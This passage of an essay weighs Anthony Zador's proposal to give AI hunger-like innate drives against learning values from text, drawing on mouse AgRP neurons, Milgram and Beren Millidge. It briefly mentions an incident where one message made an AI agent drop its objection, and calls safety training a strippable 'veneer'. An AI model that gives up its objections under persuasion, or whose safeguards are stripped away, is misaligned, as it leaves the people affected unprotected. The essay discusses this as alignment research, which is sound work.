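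Zador proposes giving AI something like the arrangement in animals, where a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger system for thinking. Hunger is a good example. A mouse has roughly ten thousand AgRP neurons out of some 70 million in its brain, and they can direct everything it knows about its surroundings toward finding food. Asterisk describes the innate part of the brain as somewhat able to change, but far less so than the cortex. Nora can learn new recipes, read about nutrition and change her mind about meat, and she will still be hungry by the evening. Nobody could talk her out of being hungry, whereas one message made the agent drop its objection.

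However, hunger may be so durable because it depends on bodily signals that arguments can't change. A want such as "don't harm others" depends on what the learner believes is harmful, and beliefs can change. Milgram's participants had human drives and believed they were hurting someone, yet most kept giving shocks when an authority figure told them to. By Zador's definition, they didn't care either, or at least not enough. His proposal therefore depends on how a few innate circuits could stay linked to an abstract concept as the concept changes, which is the part of human motivation that researchers understand least.

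The AI systems in the incident had learned mainly from human text, which is full of people's values. If a model can learn those values from text, there may be no need to identify innate rewards or predict anything from them. Beren Millidge's view that human values are mostly cultural concepts also suggests this.

Zador answers that reading produces knowledge, and that the motivation comes from a last round of training that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour. A caption in the essay calls this training a "veneer" that can easily be stripped away. One incident can't show that all such training is shallow, and the agents that stopped had learned from text too. An installed drive wouldn't necessarily be safer from tampering, because someone who can retrain a model could probably also delete its drives. It might hold up better against persuasion and further learning if designers could make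 it depend on a signal that is as hard to change by argument as hunger is.

Text is clearly more useful than innate drives for finding out what people value. A model trained on thousands of accounts of family meals and memorials could guess a lot about Nora's dinner, while someone who knew only about the drives for salt, fat and warmth could guess very little. Knowing the drives would be more useful for questions that no existing text can answer directly, such as what children would grow up to care about if machines raised them.
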